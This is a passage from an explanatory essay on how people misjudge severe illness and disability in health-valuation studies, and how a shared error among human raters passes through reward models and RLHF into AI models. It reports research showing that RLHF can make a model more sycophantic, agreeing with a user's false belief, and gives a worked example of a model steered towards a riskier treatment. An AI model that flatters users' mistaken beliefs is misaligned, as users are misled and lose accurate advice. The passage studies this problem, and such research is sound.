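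The patients made a similar mistake in the other direction. They estimated that their mood would have averaged 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease, which is much happier than the healthy people were. Patients thought the disease had lowered their mood in a typical week by about 0.55 points, while healthy people thought it would lower theirs by about 1.05. The measured difference was 0.13. Having the illness therefore seems to have roughly halved the error, unless these patients would have been unusually cheerful in good health.

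In the TTO, patients who value their own state have to compare it with full health. If they think full health is better than it is, they will offer to give up too many years to get it, and their values will be too low. This mistake therefore can't be why patients' values are higher than the public's, and without it the gap would be even wider.

Dialysis is a serious burden, but the patients reported little pain or discomfort, averaging 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.1 for the healthy people. The study is strong evidence that people overestimate the misery of living with kidney failure, but very weak evidence about how they would judge a life of severe nerve pain.

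### How far people adapt to disability

The dialysis study compared patients with other people, so it could not show how the patients had felt before they became ill. Panel surveys can, because they question the same people every year. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) used a British panel survey to follow people who became too disabled to work. They classed a disability as severe if the person could not do at least one of four things (housework, climbing stairs, dressing and walking for ten minutes) and as moderate otherwise. They estimated that adaptation made up for about 50% of the loss of life satisfaction from a moderate disability but only about 30% of the loss from a severe one. German data gave similar results.

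Large differences in life satisfaction remained. On a scale from 1 to 7, people without a disability averaged 5.28, moderately disabled people 4.69 and severely disabled people 4.05. Healthy people are therefore right to expect severe disability to make life worse, though they may still exaggerate how much.

Even partial adaptation is in dispute. The psychologist Richard Lucas analysed the same British and German surveys and found essentially no adaptation. Oswald and Powdthavee think the results differ because of the statistical methods, though they aren't certain. Their method compares each person only with themselves at other times, while Lucas's also uses differences between people. Lucas did find that people adapt to some events. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, the average person returned to their earlier level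 of well-being within about two years of marrying and about seven years after being widowed, but not after divorce or job loss.

Adaptation may also depend on whether people expect their condition to end. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues tracked patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Patients whose colostomy was permanent adapted, while those who could hope to have it reversed did not. If this applies more widely, two patients with the same symptoms could adapt differently, and a rater would need to know what each had been told to expect.

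### Changed standards and missing patients

The remaining explanations concern the patients' answers. One is response shift, in which a person's standard for rating health changes as their health does. An 80-year-old may call their health "good" because it is good for 80, and a patient may compare themselves with others in the same waiting room. They would then give a higher rating than someone who feels the same but uses the words differently.

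Riis and colleagues could not rule out that "very pleasant" meant something more modest to a dialysis patient than to a healthy person. They doubted it because earlier research had found a larger gap, not a smaller one, when the points on the scale were clearly defined. Brazier and colleagues add that changing one's standards is sometimes part of coping. If someone no longer expects to run and no longer minds, their higher rating partly reflects a real improvement in how they feel.

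The patients who answer surveys may also be better off than those who don't. Some patients are too ill to take part, and others may not want to discuss a condition that has ruined their lives. Researchers also avoid asking terminally ill people to imagine a cure. In the Swedish survey, only 4.1% of people reported the worst level of pain and 0.1% the worst level of mobility. Brazier and colleagues roughly calculate that finding 200 people in one of the rarer EQ-5D states could require screening a million.

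Selective participation does not seem to explain the dialysis result. About two-thirds of the eligible patients declined to take part, but most of those who received a short questionnaire filled it in, and they reported an average mood of 0.74. This may not hold for worse conditions. Peeters mentions a study of states worse than death in which most of the patients could not complete or understand the task. The data may therefore leave out people in extreme states because of how severe those states are.

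### Which of these are mistakes

Healthy people who predict that years on dialysis will make them miserable are mistaken, as researchers can show by comparing the prediction with how patients feel. Picturing the onset of illness, concentrating on the losses and failing to foresee adaptation can all lead to this mistake, though the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. Healthy people would also be mistaken if they underestimated how much depression reduces enjoyment, but that mistake would make their ratings too favourable.

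Patients are mistaken when they overestimate how happy they would have been without the illness, and they may also be too dismissive of conditions milder than their own. Patients whose ratings reflect response shift are answering sensibly by their own standard, but a researcher makes a mistake by treating "good" from a patient and "good" from a healthy person as the same amount of health.

Several other causes don't involve anyone misjudging illness. Some are faults in how researchers collect data, such as descriptions of illness that lack detail and samples that leave out some patients. Peeters also suggests that patients value their own state more highly because it is theirs, just as people often want more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it. This could explain why the gap is largest when patients value their own health.

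Healthy and sick people can also disagree about what matters. Riis and colleagues note that people care about meaning, achievement and identity as well as mood. A pianist who would give up five of their ten remaining years to keep the use of both hands might know that they would be cheerful again within a year of losing it. Mood reports prompted by a beeping computer could confirm that prediction without showing that five years was too much to give up.

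## Ratings of states judged worse than death

The difference between the public's values and patients' values matters most at the bottom of the scale, where a value can imply that a person would be better off dead. Researchers have had to modify the time trade-off (TTO) to value such states, and the modification they choose partly determines how low the values can go. All of the evidence comes from health economics rather than AI ratings.

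### How years of life become a negative number

In an ordinary TTO, people who would give up all ten years in a state show only that its value is 0 or less. Finding out how much less takes another question. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead according to the EQ-5D UK value set*, describe the one behind the older UK value set. Interviewers offered a life with some years in the bad state and some in full health, and varied the mix until it seemed no better or worse than dying immediately. If that happens at x years in the state and y years in full health, then

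x × value + y × 1 = 0, so value = −y / x

Someone who would accept at most four bad years in exchange for six good ones rates the state at −6/4, or −1.5. The rating is −9 if they would accept at most one bad year for nine good ones, and −39 if they would accept at most three bad months for nine and three-quarter good years.

No state can be worth more than 1, but these numbers have no lower limit, so a few people can lower the average a lot. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, says researchers usually prevent this by limiting values to −1, which Schneider calls rather arbitrary. One way is to rescale the answers afterwards, for example by dividing the good years by all the years in the mix. That turns −1.5 into −0.6, −9 into −0.9 and −39 into −0.975. Rescaling keeps the answers in order but changes what they mean. The person who answered −9 thought that one bad year cancelled out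 nine good ones, so the ten years together were worth nothing. At −0.9, the same ten years come out as worth 8.1 good years.

Newer interviews build the limit into the question, using a "lead time" of ten healthy years. People compare ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state with a life of t years in full health. When the two seem equally good,

10 + 10 × value = t, so value = (t − 10) / 10

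If five healthy years seem as good as the whole twenty, the value is −0.5. If dying now seems as good as the whole twenty, or better, the value is −1 and the questions stop. For *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (2017), Devlin, Shah and colleagues interviewed 996 adults in England this way. Of the answers, 400 (4.0%) were −1 and only 145 lay between 0 and −0.5, so people who thought a state worse than death often thought it much worse. The study's statistical model sensibly treated −1 as "−1 or lower", but the interviews did not measure how much lower anyone would have gone. Someone who rated two states −1 could not have reported that one was ten times as bad as the other.

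### Three values for the worst state

Britain's three published value sets for the EQ-5D questionnaire give different values to the worst state it can describe, which has the most serious problems in all five areas of health.

| Value set | Interviews | Levels per question | Task | Worst state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older UK set | 1993 | 3 | TTO, with the older question for states worse than death | −0.594 |
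| English set | 2012–13 | 5 | TTO with lead time, plus choices between pairs of states | −0.285 |
| New UK set | 2023 | 5 | TTO with lead time | −0.567 |

Ten years in the worst state cancel out almost six years of full health in the older set, but less than three in the English set. Public fear of extreme illness is unlikely to have halved in twenty years and then risen again in the next ten. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, list other differences between the sets, including whose preferences researchers collected, what task they used and how they modelled the answers. They applied the English and new UK sets to the same answers from 7,169 adults in a national health survey. Among people who called their own health very bad, the average value was 0.313 with the English set and 0.243 with the new UK set, mainly because the new set deducts more for severe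 pain.

The limit of −1 can't explain that difference, since interviewers used the lead-time question for both. But Devlin and colleagues also asked people to choose between pairs of states, without mentioning death or how long the states would last, and combined those choices with the TTO answers. They assumed that 150 people who gave 0 to more than one state were unwilling to go lower, and modelled those answers as "0 or lower". The interviewer also affected the results, since some interviewers recorded more values below 0 than others.

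NICE (2026) did not recommend the English set, because an independent review had raised concerns about its data and modelling. Cheng and colleagues say these criticisms remain contested. A separate team checked the new UK study's data while the study was running. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* also reports that the researchers dropped any answers that participants said they would reconsider. These steps are a reason to trust −0.567 more than −0.285, though nobody has a correct value to compare either with.

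Its closeness to the older −0.594 is weaker support than it looks, because two value sets can agree about the worst state and still disagree about many of the states above it. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) reports that the average value across all possible states is 0.137 in the older set and 0.322 in the new one. The older set subtracts an extra 0.269 from any state that includes an extreme problem, and 211 of its 243 states do.

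A negative value also depends on what people think of being dead, which no respondent has experienced. Devlin and colleagues found groups of people who used the scale very differently, and suggested that their views about death might be the reason. Schneider reports that the share of EQ-5D states with negative values ranges from 2% in Zimbabwe to 60% in Singapore. That range seems too wide to come only from disagreement about illness.

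### Swedes who live in these states

Bernfort and colleagues studied how people felt about their lives when their health had a negative value in the older UK set. They used a postal survey about chronic pain, sent to 10,000 people aged 65 or over in two Swedish municipalities. Of the 6,611 who gave usable answers, 1.8% were in states that the UK set puts below death. These 115 or so people were 81 on average, and two-thirds were women.

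About 45% of respondents in these states said they were happy or fairly happy. 46% called their life in general quite satisfactory or better, and 43% were not dissatisfied with the past four weeks. On a 0 to 10 satisfaction scale, about a third were fairly to very satisfied and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied. Their answers were worse than other respondents', as expected. Bernfort and colleagues concluded that the UK value set may rank people roughly correctly but assign values that are too low.

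This is good evidence against assuming that a negative value means misery, but it doesn't show how many of these people would rather be dead, because Bernfort and colleagues didn't ask anyone to compare their life with death. Someone can be unhappy and still want very much to go on living, so the 55% who were "not so happy" aren't evidence for the UK set either. The sickest people may also be missing. A third of those invited did not respond, and response rates were lower among women and the oldest people, the groups in which negative states were most common.

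The respondents were also elderly Swedes, while the values came from British adults of all ages. Being unable to walk may bother a person of 85 much less than a person of 30. About a third of the states in the older UK set have negative values, so some of the 115 may have been only just below 0. The survey is therefore better evidence about serious disability in old age than about agony.

Sweden's value set, in which people valued their own current health, has no negative values. Schneider gives the value of the worst state as 0.34. But hardly anyone in the survey had the worst level of mobility, so this figure must come mostly from a model's extrapolation rather than from people living in that state.

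### When a longer life counts as a loss

Multiplying the value of a health state by the time spent in it gives a total in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health or its equivalent. If the value is negative, each extra year of life lowers the total. In Schneider's example, a patient called Alice is in a state valued at −0.1. Her current treatment will keep her alive for ten years, and a new one that costs the same would keep her alive for twenty. The new treatment would lower her total from −1 to −2 QALYs, so by this calculation she should not receive it, even if it is free and she is desperate to have it.

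Negative values can also harm other patients. Suppose Bob and Claire have the same disease as Alice but are in states worth 0.2 and 0.4. A treatment that adds ten years to each life costs an extra £38,000 per patient in Schneider's calculation. For Bob and Claire alone, that is about £12,700 per QALY, which is under a limit of £20,000. Including Alice raises the figure to about £22,800, so none of the three gets the treatment. If her state counted as 0 instead of −0.1, the figure would be £19,000 and all three would get it.

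Schneider thinks this happens unnoticed. In one study of 2,073 people waiting for a hip replacement, 18.9% were in states with negative values, which the median value of 0.36 did not reveal. Schneider estimates that the older UK set would also give negative values to the states of about 840,000 adults in England. Schneider accepts that some people find their lives worse than death, and that they may refuse treatment, but objects to letting the public's average answer decide whether somebody else's life is worse than death.

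Even if the public's preferences should count because the public pays for the health service, Schneider argues that a TTO doesn't reveal the relevant preference. People who say they would rather die than be confined to bed are talking about themselves, and most would be appalled to learn that their answer had counted against treating someone else. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a 2026 commentary from the Office of Health Economics, similarly notes that people's preferences about their own health, which value sets measure, can differ from their views on how a health service should share out its resources, which studies of priorities measure.

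Others might say that patients like Alice rate their lives highly only because they have lowered their expectations. This matters for deciding whether a state is worth 0.5 or 0.7, but it is a poor reason to tell someone who wants to live that she is mistaken. Schneider's argument is less helpful for infants and unconscious patients, who can't say what they want, so somebody else has to judge for them. Schneider leaves these cases aside, apart from suggesting that doctors ask what the patient would have decided.

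A better objection is that negative values can benefit patients. With the older UK set, moving someone from the worst state to full health for a year gains 1.59 QALYs, compared with 1 for giving a healthy person another year. If every negative value became 0, relieving the worst suffering would count for over a third less. Schneider concedes this advantage but replies that it doesn't justify the harm to people like Alice. Using negative values to measure relief from suffering, but not to value extra years that a patient wants, could keep the advantage and avoid the harm. However, a single table of values would no longer serve both purposes.

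*Drop Dead* (2020), a paper published by the Office of Health Economics, argues that calculating QALY gains does not require a distinction between states better and worse than death. This is easy to see when a treatment improves health without changing how long people live, because going from −0.5 to −0.2 is the same gain as going from 0.2 to 0.5. Alice's case is harder because her treatment adds years of life, and the calculation has to give those years some value.

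### The same state with three months to live

How many health states people rate as worse than death also depends on the circumstances they imagine. In *Does context matter?* (Kinchin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 5,371 adults in Australia, Ireland and the UK each completed twenty tasks, picking the best and worst of two EQ-5D health states and immediate death. For half of the tasks, they first read a scenario in which they had a terminal illness, with either three months or two years to live and either limited or adequate support.

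The share of EQ-5D states valued below death was higher when the scenario included three months to live and limited support, although the descriptions of mobility, pain and so on were the same. In a model of the British answers, the share rose from 12.2% of all states to 24.6%. It rose from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia and from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland.

The story mainly changed how people rated death, and did not consistently change how much weight they gave to pain, mobility or the other problems. In Australia, only the bleakest version had a statistically significant effect on ratings of death. In Ireland, only the version with two years and limited support did, so the near tripling of the Irish share under the bleakest version is weak evidence. Small shifts can also move many states across 0 if their values were already close to it.

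Kinchin and colleagues suggest that people may prefer life to death more strongly when they have more of it left. If so, raters who call a state worse than death are partly judging the patient's whole situation. A rater who reads about unbearable pain might reasonably answer differently for a 30-year-old with family nearby than for someone dying alone, and if the description doesn't specify the patient, the rater has to imagine one. But the respondents in this study were imagining a terminal illness as well as a state of health, so their answers may contain two experience gaps.

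### Pain beyond the end of the scale

The EQ-5D was designed for ordinary illness and has one item for pain. The highest level of that item, "extreme", has to cover everything from severe back pain to being burned. The EQ-5D has no item for terror, breathlessness or being at someone else's mercy, so it can record much of what makes torture terrible only as anxiety, if at all.

The English value set subtracts 0.335 for extreme pain and 0.289 for extreme anxiety or depression. Someone with both and no other problems would score 0.376, well above 0, the value for being dead. Such a person would probably also struggle to wash or work, which would lower the score further. But problems with walking, self-care and usual activities account for just over half of the gap between full health and the worst state, so the worst state is closer to severe disability with pain than to pure agony. Moving from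 severe to extreme anxiety or depression lowers the value by only 0.004, so the value set hardly distinguishes a very bad depression from the worst one it can describe.

Rating scales can exaggerate differences between the worst states as well as compress them. In *How is the most severe health state being valued by the general population?*, Gandhi, Thumboo and colleagues (2014) had 1,015 people in Singapore rate EQ-5D states on a drawing of a thermometer marked from 0 to 100. The interviewers called the worst state "all-worst", and 74% of people considered it worse than death. Those people rated it about 25 points below an otherwise identical state with moderate instead of extreme pain. Based on how the sample rated pain in other states, the difference should have been about 7 points.

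Gandhi and colleagues suspect that some people reacted to the name "all-worst" rather than the description. Another cause may be the procedure, which fixed each person's least-liked state at 0. Many people avoid the ends of a scale, so they may have placed the other states well above 0 and left an artificial gap. The same two effects could influence raters who score an AI's answer about "torture" or "agony", although this study concerned health states.

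The 0 to 10 pain scale has a similar problem at the top. If 10 means the worst pain a person can imagine, it means different things to someone whose worst pain was a broken wrist and someone who has had cluster headaches, which are attacks of excruciating pain around one eye. Someone who has rated a kidney stone 10 also has no higher number for a worse pain. Asking people who have had several severe pains to rank them would avoid some of these problems, because each person would be comparing pains they have had. But they would be ranking most of them from memory, and a ranking doesn't show whether the worst pain was slightly worse than the second or twenty times worse.

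For rare catastrophes, that distance can decide the answer. The back operation, for example, carries a one-in-500 risk of nerve pain. If the sore back counts as moderate pain, relief from it is worth 0.084 a year in the English set. Going from moderate to extreme pain lowers the value by 0.251, only three times as much, so the operation is clearly the better choice. It would still be better if nerve pain had the lowest value possible in the interviews, −1. Falling from 0.916 to −1 is about 23 times as bad as the relief is good, and exercise becomes the better choice only at 500 times. Someone who had lived with the nerve pain and thought it a thousand times as bad as the relief is good could not record that on this scale.

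## How a shared error in ratings reaches the trained model

A rater's mistake about an extreme outcome affects users only if it carries over into the trained model. The formulas behind reward models suggest that a mistake most raters share does carry over. This argument is mostly theoretical, though experiments on other biases in AI ratings support parts of it.

### From choices to rewards

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y has a reward r(y), and that the chance of a rater preferring y to another response y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

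P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, raters split evenly. A difference of 0.5 means 62% prefer y, and a difference of 5 means over 99% do. Training uses the formula in reverse, so if 62% of raters prefer y, the fitted difference is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that this procedure brings the model's predicted choice frequencies as close as possible to those in the data, with more weight on pairs that raters compare more often. The reward therefore summarizes raters' choices and is only as accurate about nerve pain as those choices are.

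More ratings reduce the effect of random errors, such as careless clicks or misread sentences. With 100 independent raters, the share who prefer y will typically differ from the share in the whole population of raters by about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 by about half a point. But if most of that population underestimates the pain, the population's share is itself wrong, and extra ratings only bring the estimate closer to that wrong share.

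### A model of shifted ratings

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe this kind of error with a simple model. Let p0 be the probability that raters prefer y to y′ when nothing distorts their judgement. Suppose that a fraction f of the ratings come from people whose condition changes that probability by δ (delta). The average preference in the data is then

p0 + f × δ

and the fitted reward difference changes by

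shift = ln[(p0 + fδ) / (1 − p0 − fδ)] − ln[p0 / (1 − p0)]

For instance, if a fifth of the ratings move by 15 points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward difference rises from 0 to about 0.12.

The next stage of training can magnify this small shift in the reward difference. Let λ (lambda) be the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original form. In the ideal result, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities total 1. A shift in the reward difference therefore multiplies the odds of y over y′ by exp(shift/λ). A shift of 0.12 multiplies them by 1.13 if λ is 1, but by 3.3 if λ is 0.1.

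Raters who work in similar conditions can also make a dataset look more reliable than it is. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where the correlation between ratings within a group is 0.1. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. The correlation raises the uncertainty in an even split from about 1.6 percentage points to about 7, which makes the shared error harder to detect. The average error is still f × δ, as it would be if the ratings were independent.

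Their model is a hypothesis about distressed raters. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among such raters. They don't apply the model to raters who lack experience, but the algebra still works because it doesn't depend on what causes the shift. The fraction f would probably be much larger for these raters, because strain may affect some raters on some days, while nearly all raters are free of agony nearly all the time. The size of δ for extreme outcomes is unknown.

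There is better evidence that training amplifies a shared bias once it is in the rewards. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that a bias towards agreement among raters can make a trained model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's false belief, even with unlimited ratings. They also took questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When they sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions as the number of samples grew, and less common on the rest. Sycophancy is a different problem from an experience gap, but a shared misjudgement of pain would pass through the same stages.

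### A 1% risk of agony

Suppose a user asks an AI model to choose between two treatments. Option A carries a 1% risk of a state worth −100. Option B has no such risk but is certain to cause a harm worth −0.5, perhaps weeks of mild discomfort. (The numbers are invented.) The expected value of A is −1 and that of B is −0.5, so B is better by 0.5.

Suppose that 95% of raters are comfortable and follow the projection-bias formula with a = 0.6. They value the state at 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 0, or −40. To them A is worth −0.4, so they prefer it to B by 0.1. The other 5% value the state correctly. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct raters choose B 62.2% of the time and the comfortable raters choose it 47.5% of the time, so raters overall choose B 48.2% of the time.

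| | All raters correct | 5% correct, 95% with a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that favour B | 62.2% | 48.2% |
| Fitted reward of B minus that of A | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Effect of training on the odds of B over A, with λ = 0.1 | multiplied by 148 | multiplied by 0.49 |
| Recommendations of B after training, if half before | 99% | 33% |

With these ratings, the model recommends A two times out of three, whereas it would almost always recommend B if the ratings were correct. About 10,000 of every million users who take A end up in the state.

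The company's usual test wouldn't reveal the problem. Engineers check a reward model against ratings that they held back from training, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that these ratings will contain the same error if they came from the same raters. Here, a reward model that favours A would agree with 51.8% of the held-back ratings, while one that correctly favours B would agree with only 48.2%.

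The example assumes that raters know the risk is 1% and weigh it properly, that the two answers differ in no other way, that the reward model fits this pair exactly, and that training reaches its ideal result. It also assumes that one unit of value equals one unit of reward, which determines how consistently raters choose. If raters always picked the answer they thought better, however slight their preference, 95% would pick A and the reward difference would be −2.9 instead of −0.07. The figures are therefore not estimates for any real system.

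A single rater's ranking flips at a = 0.5, where the state seems half as bad as it is and the two options look equal. If 5% of the raters in the pool are correct, the fitted ranking flips at about 0.53. With a smaller error of a = 0.4, close to the rough figure from the snack experiment, B still ranks first, but the trained model recommends it 77% of the time rather than 99%.

A minority of correct raters could fix the ranking. At a = 0.6, about 17% would bring A and B level, because these raters favour B more strongly than the others favour A. Restoring the full difference of 0.5 would require every rater to be correct.

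### A disability that raters overrate

The same bias can make a lasting disability look too bad. Suppose option C carries a 1% risk of a disability that would be worth −100 to someone who never adapted but is worth −30 to someone who has. Option D, like B, is certain to be worth −0.5. If we leave aside the period before adaptation, C has an expected value of −0.3, which is 0.2 better than D.

Healthy raters with a = 0.6 value the disability at 0.4 × (−30) + 0.6 × (−100) = −72, because they partly project their own unadapted reaction onto a person who has lived with it for years. They therefore prefer D by 0.22. If 5% of raters are correct, 45% of ratings favour C, and training with λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of C over D by about 0.14, compared with 7.4 if all ratings were correct. A single rater's ranking flips at a ≈ 0.29, a lower value than in the first example.

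The resulting model would steer people away from a treatment that is worth the risk. Multiplying raters' valuations of both states by 2.5 would correct the value of the agony to −100 but move the value of the disability to −180, six times as bad as it should be.

### Why choices don't reveal mistakes

In these examples the true values are known because they are invented. A company with real ratings sees only that raters lean towards A. One rater may believe agony should count at its full −100 but fail to imagine how bad it is, and so rate it at −40. Another may understand it perfectly and think it is worth −40. A third may value it at −100 but think the risk is 0.4%. All three put A at −0.4 and will make the same choice.

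More questions would identify the third rater, who would judge differently if the agony were certain. The extra questions wouldn't distinguish the first two raters from each other, because a comfortable rater's choices depend only on (1 − a) × value at any level of risk, and this is −40 for both.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, representing what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. So even someone who could predict what a person would do in every situation could not work out from this alone what the person wants.

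Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that people are perfectly rational and whatever they do is exactly what they want. Another is that they want nothing and would act the same way whatever the stakes. For any sensible account of a person, there is also one about as simple in which the person wants the opposite and chooses as badly as possible. This part of the argument is less secure than the first, because it relies on a judgement about which programming languages are reasonable for measuring simplicity, and on informal reasons for thinking that a sensible account would be complicated.

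Ordinary RLHF uses something close to the first absurd explanation, with random noise added. It treats what raters choose as what they value, so it takes −40 to be the value of the agony.

Doing better requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, claims about what people want or what counts as rational that researchers can't learn from observation. If researchers assumed that people judge pain correctly while they feel it, they could estimate a by comparing the same rater's choices in and out of pain. But the changing preferences of women in labour show how contentious that assumption is.

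*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats the information in human feedback on AI systems as depending on a model of what the evaluators believe. It allows that several sets of values may fit the feedback even with such a model.

But the assumptions may not have to be exact. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a small mistake about how people choose can, in the worst case, lead to an arbitrarily large mistake about what they value. Under mild conditions on human behaviour, though, the mistake about values grows only in proportion to the mistake about choices. In the example of the two treatments, a developer who corrected the −40 using any value of a between 0.2 and 1 would get a figure below −50 and rank B first. A value near the top of that range could overcorrect, since a = 0.9 would put the agony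 at −400.

### Why rare outcomes are hard to learn from

Even with perfect raters, a reward model may learn little about extreme outcomes, because few requests involve such outcomes and rare comparisons have little influence on the fit. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) argues that the parts of a reward model that handle rare situations get too little training, so they tend to make confident and inconsistent predictions.

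Pukdee and colleagues found that a reward model trained on comparisons from one kind of request can be less accurate on another. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on general requests. The models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety were right about 74–75% of the time, compared with 82% for the model trained on general requests. They didn't test whether models trained on ordinary requests are less accurate on questions about agony, but this could easily be the case.

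Some comparisons also contain much more information than others. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the amount as proportional to p(1 − p), other things being equal, where p is the chance that a rater picks the first option. It is highest when raters split evenly and about 25 times lower when 99% of them agree. The paper compares a lopsided choice to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which a spectator learns little about either player's skill. Asking raters to choose between agony and a mild headache is similarly uninformative, because nearly everyone will pick the headache, whether they think agony is 50 times as bad or 5,000 times.

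The informative questions are close trade-offs like A against B, which take many ratings to settle. In the worked example, mistaken raters prefer A 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split takes about 1,500 independent ratings, or roughly 32,000 if raters are as clustered as in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) also proves that even unlimited comparisons without errors can produce a model far worse than the best available one, because a comparison records which response is better but not by how much. Suppose a model can't tell ten kinds of patient apart and must give them all the same advice. A risky treatment is better by 1 for nine kinds of patient but worse by 100 for the tenth. Perfect raters would favour it in nine comparisons out of ten, although on average it is worse by 9.1. Raters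 who had lived through the pain of the tenth kind of patient would make the same choices, so using them wouldn't help.

Noise in the ratings can give some information about how strong the preferences are. When raters prefer one response 99% of the time, the corresponding reward difference is 4.6, compared with only 0.4 when they prefer it 60% of the time. As Shapira and colleagues note, a few strong preferences can therefore outweigh many weak ones in the other direction. But this helps only if the reward model can distinguish the tenth patient from the others.

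### When the error makes no difference

In many decisions, the options differ too much for the error to change their ranking. With a = 0.6, raters rank the two treatments wrongly only if B's harm is between 0.4 and 1. If it were 0.1, they would correctly prefer B despite underrating the agony, and if it were 2, they would correctly prefer A. For the same reason, people don't need an accurate idea of agony to refuse a slightly shorter wait at the clinic that carries a 1% risk of it.

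The harm from one bad choice is also limited by the size of the error. Underrating the agony by 60 changes the apparent value of A by 0.6, and a user who takes A loses 0.5. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proves a similar limit, under simplified conditions, for raters who are wrong about an AI agent's abilities. If they misjudge the value of one action by e, the agent's total return falls by at most e/(1 − γ), where γ (gamma) is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before. The limit is weaker for an agent that plans far ahead, since at γ = 0.99 it is 100 times e.

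Training has little to amplify if the original model almost never recommends A. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the change depends on how often the original model gives each kind of answer, and it approaches zero when one kind is nearly absent. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model reduces both the damage from flawed ratings and the benefit of correct ones. With λ = 1, the flawed ratings would multiply the odds of B by 0.93, and correct ones by only 1.65.

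Written rules can make the raters' valuation irrelevant. If a company forbids its model to help with torture, a model that follows the rule will refuse however bad the raters think torture is. Written principles can also keep some biases out of training. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored items and deliberately biased a set of preference labels towards gender stereotypes in job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained models, and it spread to film recommendations. Rewards based on the scored items passed on much less of it, because one item covered treating people differently by gender but no item covered which gender should benefit.

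It would be harder to keep out an error about the badness of pain. Principles for medical advice need to count the risk of severe harm, and someone has to decide how much weight to give it. Gaebler and colleagues estimated their weights from rankings by AI models, using only 89 of the items because many of the others came up too rarely, if at all, to give much information about their weights. They also tried a version in which bad behaviour could never raise a response's reward. That would stop a model from learning that agony is good, but it wouldn't correct the error of raters who value agony at −40 instead of −100, since they already agree that it is bad.

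## What AI rating data and trained models show so far

The formulas show how a shared misjudgement of agony would reach users, but finding out whether raters make one requires data from AI raters and trained models. The closest studies so far concern offensive posts, chatbot replies and ordinary life stories. Raters in these studies were not asked about torture or the most severe pain.

### Having an experience and having it in mind

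Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed ran the most direct test of raters' experience for *Activating the Annotator*, from October 2026. Each of their 104 raters scored ten posts from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). The posts were about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality, and were deliberately ambiguous. Each could pass for an ordinary opinion but would probably read differently to someone from the group it concerned.

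Half of the raters had relevant experience, such as having migrated, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other raters. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 61% of the time (p = .61).

Preparation before rating mattered more. Sixty raters read about a local dispute on the same theme and discussed it with an AI interviewer. An AI model then turned each rater's answers into a first-person account of about 170 words, which they could reread while rating. The other 44 went straight to the posts. The interviewed group gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the other group, and 17.3% of its ratings were "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5%. The interview made a bigger difference to raters who had not been recruited for relevant experience. Many of them drew on other parts of their lives, such as their class or where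 they grew up.

The interview also lowered agreement, from 0.111 to 0.066 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Average ratings of posts about religion became harsher, rising from 2.53 to 3.33. The average for posts about gender hardly changed, but the ratings spread out because some raters raised their scores and others lowered them. A few raters gave their own background as the reason for a lower rating.

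Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the higher harm ratings could be a demand effect, with participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They treat the fall in agreement as evidence against this because a demand effect should bring ratings closer together, but it could also spread them apart if only some participants responded to it. They also warn that the sample was small, that they did not correct their secondary results for the number of tests, and that using posts chosen to divide people probably exaggerated the effect. The AI-written accounts may also have embellished what raters told the interviewer.

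The finding about recruitment is weak too. With 52 raters in each half, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The screening was also crude, because any woman counted as having relevant experience for the posts about gender and sexuality.

The result partly resembles the torture experiments, in which having recently been cold did not affect people's judgements. But an interview that works for prejudice might not work for nerve pain, because people can recall an insult much more easily than the feeling of pain.

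### Outsiders who see too much harm or too little

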